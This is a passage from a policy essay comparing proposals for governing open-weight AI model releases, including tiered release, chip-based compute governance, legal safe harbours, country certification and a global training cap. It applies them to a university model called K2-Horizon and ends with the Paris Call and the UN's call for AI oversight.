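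Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' argument is more convincing for software, where a defender can use a model to find and fix flaws, though many organisations are slow to install the fixes.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic competes with those models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, criticized tighter scrutiny because it could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. An exemption for weaker models would reduce that danger, but not for a start-up or university that caught up with the leaders.

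The effect on institutes depends largely on how lawmakers write the exemption. If it covers models below a certain level of ability, it is unclear whether K2-Horizon would qualify. If it covers all academic developers, a university could one day publish a leading model untested. An ability limit is better, but even exempt developers would need to run a short screening test to show that their models fall below it. IFM left biological and chemical weapons out of its published safety evaluation, so it would have to do more testing.

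Amodei said testing would have to be global and include China, which he thought possible because China also has reason to fear AI-designed biological weapons. He didn't say who would run the tests or what result would block a release.

Until then, a country could reach foreign universities through hosting platforms. NTIA noted that the US government could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. Hugging Face is an American company, so such a rule could require it to refuse an untested model from IFM in Abu Dhabi. IFM could still upload the model elsewhere, but it would lose its easiest route to American and European users, which would matter to an institute seeking adoption.

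### How the other proposals would reach a university

The most difficult case for any proposal is a university in a country that hasn't joined it.

| Proposal | Who enforces it | How it reaches that university | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Developers, advised by safety institutes | Reputation, platforms and funders | A developer can refuse |
| Governed computing | Chip makers and an international agency | The chips it buys or rents | Older chips, and abuse by governments |
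| Legal safe harbours | Courts | Only if somebody can sue it | Institutes face few lawsuits |
| Certified jurisdictions | Trade authorities in member states | Its government's wish to trade | Free downloads bypass customs |
| Training cap | The US, China and other members | Loss of chips, then sanctions | Too little political support |

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Most models could stay freely downloadable. For a riskier one with clear scientific value, the developer would give the weights only to vetted researchers, as some medical databases do with patient data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without copying the weights.

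Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods. The UK's institute already works on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. But the institutes have different priorities, so a developer might get different answers in different countries. Özcan and colleagues describe Singapore's institute as more interested in particular applications and the future of the American one as uncertain.

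Of these proposals, tiered release fits academic habits best, because university scientists already ask ethics boards for permission and apply for access to sensitive data. A funder could make tiered release a condition of computing time, which would give the norm some force without a new law.

Vetted access has failed once, however, when someone leaked LLaMA's weights. A sandbox is safer, but it would prevent some of the research that makes open weights valuable, such as retraining a model on confidential hospital records. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. An institute that exists to publish models would then have to stop publishing them on the advice of a body that can't compel it.

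### Governed computing instead of restricted weights

Gomes proposes leaving weights open and controlling the hardware that trains and runs them. His first rule would make chips produce a signed record of every training run above a set size. A second would make chips report regularly to a licensing authority and reduce the performance of those that failed to. An international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would check the records. It would first ask an offender to correct the violation, then suspend its certification, and finally refer it to member states, which could cut off chips.

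The proposal includes benefits as well as controls. Development banks could subsidise governed chips for poorer countries, and regional bodies such as the African Union could do the checking, so that the US and China didn't run everything. A university without a cluster would have good reason to accept monitored computing at a low price, but IFM would have much less reason to, because it already has access to a cluster.

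Gomes's third rule conflicts with his aim of preserving openness. To prevent unauthorised copying, it would let the most capable models run only as approved copies on approved hardware. A developer can't follow that rule and also let anyone download the weights. Governed computing would therefore end open-weight release of frontier models, although smaller models could stay open.

Gomes also acknowledges that existing chips would keep working outside the system for years, and that a few companies, mainly Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would have to cooperate. A government could also use the controls to watch researchers it finds inconvenient or switch off their machines. To limit such abuse, he suggests requiring several countries to approve any shutdown, keeping public records and making the rules expire unless governments renew them. These measures would give reasonable protection against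 one government acting alone, but less against several that agree.

### Safe harbours

A legal safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it has met certain conditions. Lawmakers could, for example, shield a university from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its model if it had tested the model and published the results. The law would then reward developers for following a norm of testing and publishing, instead of replacing that norm. Gomes describes a proposal from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, for a safe harbour that would give the broadest protection to developers of lower-risk open models.

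Something similar already exists in the EU, where companies can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. This helps a developer that has duties but isn't sure how to meet them.

Most institutes face little liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A Swiss university that gives a model away may therefore already have most of the protection that a safe harbour would offer in return for testing. An injured person would also find it hard to sue a state institute in Abu Dhabi from abroad. Lawmakers would have to increase institutes' liability before they could offer relief from it, which could discourage research.

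Safe harbours would do more for companies that build products on institutes' models. If a German insurer could reduce its liability by choosing a tested model, it would have a reason to prefer one. IFM would then have a commercial reason to run the tests, even though no German court had power over it.

### Certifying countries instead of developers

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager of Oxford and eleven co-authors, proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country enforces agreed minimum standards. To put pressure on governments, members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or were made using such AI. They could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

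The proposal has an ingenious way of dealing with members that would rather not enforce the bans. A country could lose its own certificate if its laws didn't include them, so it couldn't quietly keep trading with an uncertified neighbour. National regulators would do the detailed inspections, which would reduce the risk of trade secrets leaking to foreign inspectors. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor developers for them.

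Suppose the standards required tests for biological and cyber abilities before anyone published weights, and the UAE declined to join. IFM could still release K2-Horizon. But a German insurer couldn't sell a service built on it in member countries, and Abu Dhabi could lose access to new American chips. This would put pressure on the government that funds MBZUAI, and that government can influence the university far more easily than Brussels can.

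The UAE has responded to this kind of pressure before. In March 2022, the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering that Trager and colleagues use as a model, put the country on its "grey list" for closer monitoring. The UAE strengthened its controls and came off the list in February 2024. Getting it to change course on AI would be harder, because leading in AI is a national goal, but access to chips matters more to that goal than any single model release.

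The import ban itself would be hard to enforce. Anyone can download K2-Horizon for free, and a customs officer can't tell which model an insurer's software contains. A derivative with a new name would be even harder to identify. So certification would be most useful before a release, as a way to make the UAE require tests.

It would also require countries to agree on standards. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and expanding, but a group without China would leave out the country that produces most of the strongest open-weight models.

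### A worldwide cap on training

The most drastic proposals would stop large training runs. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would ban AI development above an agreed amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a more detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, before researchers know how to make it safe, because they think that could cause human extinction.

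They reject partial measures because developers outside a pause could catch up, which also worries critics of norms. They estimate that a pause by the US alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

The US and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could keep making models stronger without using more computation.

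K2-Horizon would look very different under these rules:

| K2-Horizon model | Pre-training FLOP | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 32B | 4.2 × 10^24 | Banned |
| 375B | 2.1 × 10^24 | Banned |
| 7B | 9.1 × 10^23 | Needs approval; close to the limit |
| 36B | 6.1 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| 3.7B | 5.0 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Smallest | Just under 3 × 10^22 | Needs approval |

Falcon-180B and Apertus-70B would also have exceeded the cap, and BLOOM would have needed approval. The agreement has no general exemption for universities, though its technical body could allow exceptions for work it considered safe. Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, which is an odd presumption to apply to a university model that struggles with factual recall. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but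 they argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

The agreement could not undo the existing release, and Scher and colleagues don't claim it could. They would instead ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Turning K2-Horizon's flagship into Jais 3 took about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would have been allowed, but only with approval. Removing the flagship's safeguards would need no approval because it takes far less than 10^22 FLOP.

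People could also keep running K2-Horizon. The draft requires clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips to be in monitored buildings, so a cluster anywhere else can have at most 1,280 gigabytes of memory. One server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough to run the flagship. Two of these servers linked together would exceed the limit.

If the UAE stayed out, members would stop supplying it with chips, then impose sanctions, and might eventually act to disrupt a project they considered dangerous. Of these proposals, only this one would probably have prevented K2-Horizon's two most heavily trained models, but it would have done great harm to ordinary research to stop models that were already behind the frontier. That harm is easier to defend if the risk of extinction is close to the 10% that Scher and colleagues discuss. Someone mainly worried about cyberattacks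 could get much of the benefit from mandatory testing.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't currently have the will to adopt the agreement, and that its inspections could help authoritarian governments. They suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency between countries.

### The Paris Call and the UN's request

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

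The Paris Call does not oblige any institute to test a model or delay its release. Its signatories are governments and companies, so a French university would have new duties only if France passed a law or changed its funding conditions. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves open whether a university's open-weight model needs outside testing. The Call could still be useful if a company found a dangerous flaw in a widely used open-weight model and warned the others so they could protect their own systems.

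Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't impose one. Even if countries wrote a treaty by his deadline, it would constrain MBZUAI only if the UAE ratified it and enforced it against a university that is helping to make the country a leader in AI.
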